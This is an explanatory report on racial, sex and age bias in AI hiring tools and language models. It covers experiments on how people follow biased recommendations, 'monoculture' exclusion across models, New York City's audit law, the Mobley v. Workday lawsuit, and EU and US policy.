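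The researchers simulated the AI recommendations. Severely biased recommendations endorsed both candidates of one race and neither of the other. Moderately biased ones reproduced the preferences of the three embedding models that Wilson and Caliskan had audited, or reversed them. Since participants had to pick three of the four qualified candidates, favouring white candidates meant choosing both of them and only one of the others. For high-status jobs, they did so at these rates:

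| Recommendations | Participants who chose both white candidates |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| Unbiased | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards white candidates | 75% |
| Severely biased towards white candidates | 90% |
| Moderately biased against white candidates | 25% |
| Severely biased against white candidates | 9% |

The often quoted figure of 90% applies only to severe bias. With moderate bias, participants' choices matched the recommendations almost exactly. Even participants who rated the recommendations as poor were 45 percentage points less likely to favour white candidates for high-status jobs when the recommendations were severely biased against those candidates.

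These results are good evidence that human review does not reliably remove bias. But the four qualified résumés were deliberately similar, so participants had little reason to reject the recommendations. Recruiters who know the job and face real consequences might disagree with a tool more often.

Wilson and colleagues used only men's names to avoid mixing the effects of race and gender. Their experiment therefore cannot show whether people would follow a tool that disadvantaged Black women or one that, like many language models in hiring audits, favoured them.

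### Rejection by every model

An applicant unfairly rejected by one employer can try another. This helps less if both employers use the same tool, or different tools that make the same mistakes. In the pymetrics data, 4% of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions, or about 21 people, received no recommendations. That is a small group, but applicants who sent fewer or more applications were also rejected everywhere more often than they would have been if the decisions were independent. In Kline and colleagues' experiment, where employers did not share a single system, the rate of total rejection was consistent with independent decisions.

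In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) tested for the same problem in language models. They asked ten open models which of two invented candidates from the same occupation to interview for a job vacancy. They then changed one candidate's name and graduation date to suggest a different race, sex and age. The names came from Kline and colleagues' experiment. They ran the test for 76 occupations, with the candidates in both orders, on the base and post-trained versions of each model.

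The researchers counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose that candidate less than half the time. If each model had independently had a 50% chance of doing so, about 1% of candidates would have been excluded. The actual rate was 5.6% for base models and 17.3% for post-trained ones. Most of the increase came from models agreeing more about qualifications. Among post-trained models, the rate averaged 20.1% for older candidates and 14.5% for younger ones, and age explained most of the differences between groups.

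These percentages cannot be used to predict how many people would be rejected by every employer in a real labour market. Every model compared a candidate with the same rival for the same vacancy, so a candidate with a stronger rival could be rejected by all of them. A real applicant faces different rivals at each employer.

Bone and colleagues also estimated the interaction between race and sex in each model. The table gives their results for younger candidates in the post-trained models, as differences in percentage points from white men. The figures for Black women are sums of the rounded published estimates:

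| Model | Black men | White women | Black women | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ernie 4.5 | +3 | +3 | +2 | −4 |
| Falcon H1 | +1 | +6 | +5 | −2 |
| Gemma 3 | 0 | +5 | +5 | 0 |
| GLM 4 | +6 | +2 | +6 | −2 |
| Granite 4 | +1 | +4 | +5 | 0 |
| Ministral 3 | +1 | +1 | +3 | +1 |
| Moonlight | +4 | 0 | +6 | +2 |
| Nemotron Nano 3 | +2 | +11 | +11 | −2 |
| Olmo 3 | 0 | +3 | +3 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.5 | +1 | 0 | +4 | +3 |

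Black women's names did better than white men's in all ten models. The interaction between race and gender was statistically significant in five models. It was negative in Ernie, Falcon, GLM and Nemotron, and positive in Qwen.

By the same calculation, older Black women were 2 to 9 points ahead of white men of the same age, but 1 to 15 points behind younger Black women. An older Black woman could therefore lose more from her graduation date than she gained from her name.

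Before post-training, Black women trailed white men by about 6 points in Gemma 3 and 7 in Granite 4. Wang, Shen and Thaler, who used explicit labels, found that base models already slightly favored Black candidates. Names produced the opposite result in at least two base models, and post-training reversed it for Black women.

### New York City's audit rule

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, was the first legislation aimed directly at algorithmic hiring, according to Fortune (2026). Employers may use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year, and they must publish a summary of the results. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) requires impact ratios for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for the two combined, so an auditor must calculate a separate ratio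 for Black women. If a tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

The rule's example shows why the combined categories matter. Women have a ratio of 0.98 and Native Americans 0.85, but Native American women have 0.79. In the same example, Black women have a higher ratio (0.88) than Black men (0.81).

An auditor may omit the ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. The 17 Native American women in the example are 0.7% of the applicants, so the auditor could omit the only ratio below 0.8. The published summary would still have to include their number, their selection rate and a justification for the omission.

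The rule sets no minimum ratio. It covers only tools whose output employers rely on alone, weigh more than any other factor, or use to overrule other conclusions. Bommasani and colleagues cite research finding that employers use their discretion to decide that the law does not apply to them. They also object to the city's example because it pools data from several employers, which can hide the disparities they found in individual positions.

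A name audit would not normally satisfy the law, because the rule requires data from a tool's real use and accepts test data only when there is too little real data for a statistically significant audit.

### Mobley v. Workday

The leading American lawsuit over AI hiring is against Workday, whose software screens applicants for other companies. According to the law firm Duane Morris's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, Derek Mobley and other applicants alleged discrimination based on race, age and disability. After two rounds of motions to dismiss, Mobley went ahead with disparate impact claims on all three grounds. In November 2025 he asked the court to let him add claims of sex discrimination.

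Age has been the main issue so far. HR Dive reports that in 2025 the court gave preliminary approval for a nationwide collective action by older applicants. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, Judge Rita Lin reasoned that whether Workday's system has a disparate impact on people over 40 is a common question, even if employers weigh its recommendations differently. The law firm Wiggins Childs (2026) announced that applicants had until 7 March 2026 to join.

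Workday argued that federal age discrimination law does not let job applicants bring disparate impact claims, a position two federal appeals courts had taken. The judge allowed the claims. In June 2026 she also ruled that Workday must face claims under California law, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Law360's case page, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, reported on 6 July that she had refused to let Workday seek an immediate appeal on the age claims.

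None of these rulings decides whether the software discriminated. The collective action concerns age, so even a win for those applicants would not show how the software treats Black women.

### European duties and federal policy

The European Union's AI Act classifies systems for recruiting and selecting people as high-risk. According to Kitahara and Yamaguchi, providers of these systems must meet requirements for documented risk management, data governance, transparency and human oversight. None of these requirements is a numerical test like the four-fifths rule. Wilson and colleagues' experiment suggests that human oversight may have little effect if reviewers follow the tool's recommendations.

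Bommasani and colleagues write that the duties would begin on 2 August 2026, but the European Commission had already proposed in November 2025 to postpone them for such systems to as late as December 2027.

President Trump's Executive Order 14281 of April 2025 told US federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate impact law. Bommasani and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the order's effect on employment discrimination policy was still unclear. The order did not repeal Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination, and applicants can still sue, as Mobley did. But an applicant rarely has the selection rates needed to calculate an impact ratio, especially for a group as specific as Black women applying for one job.
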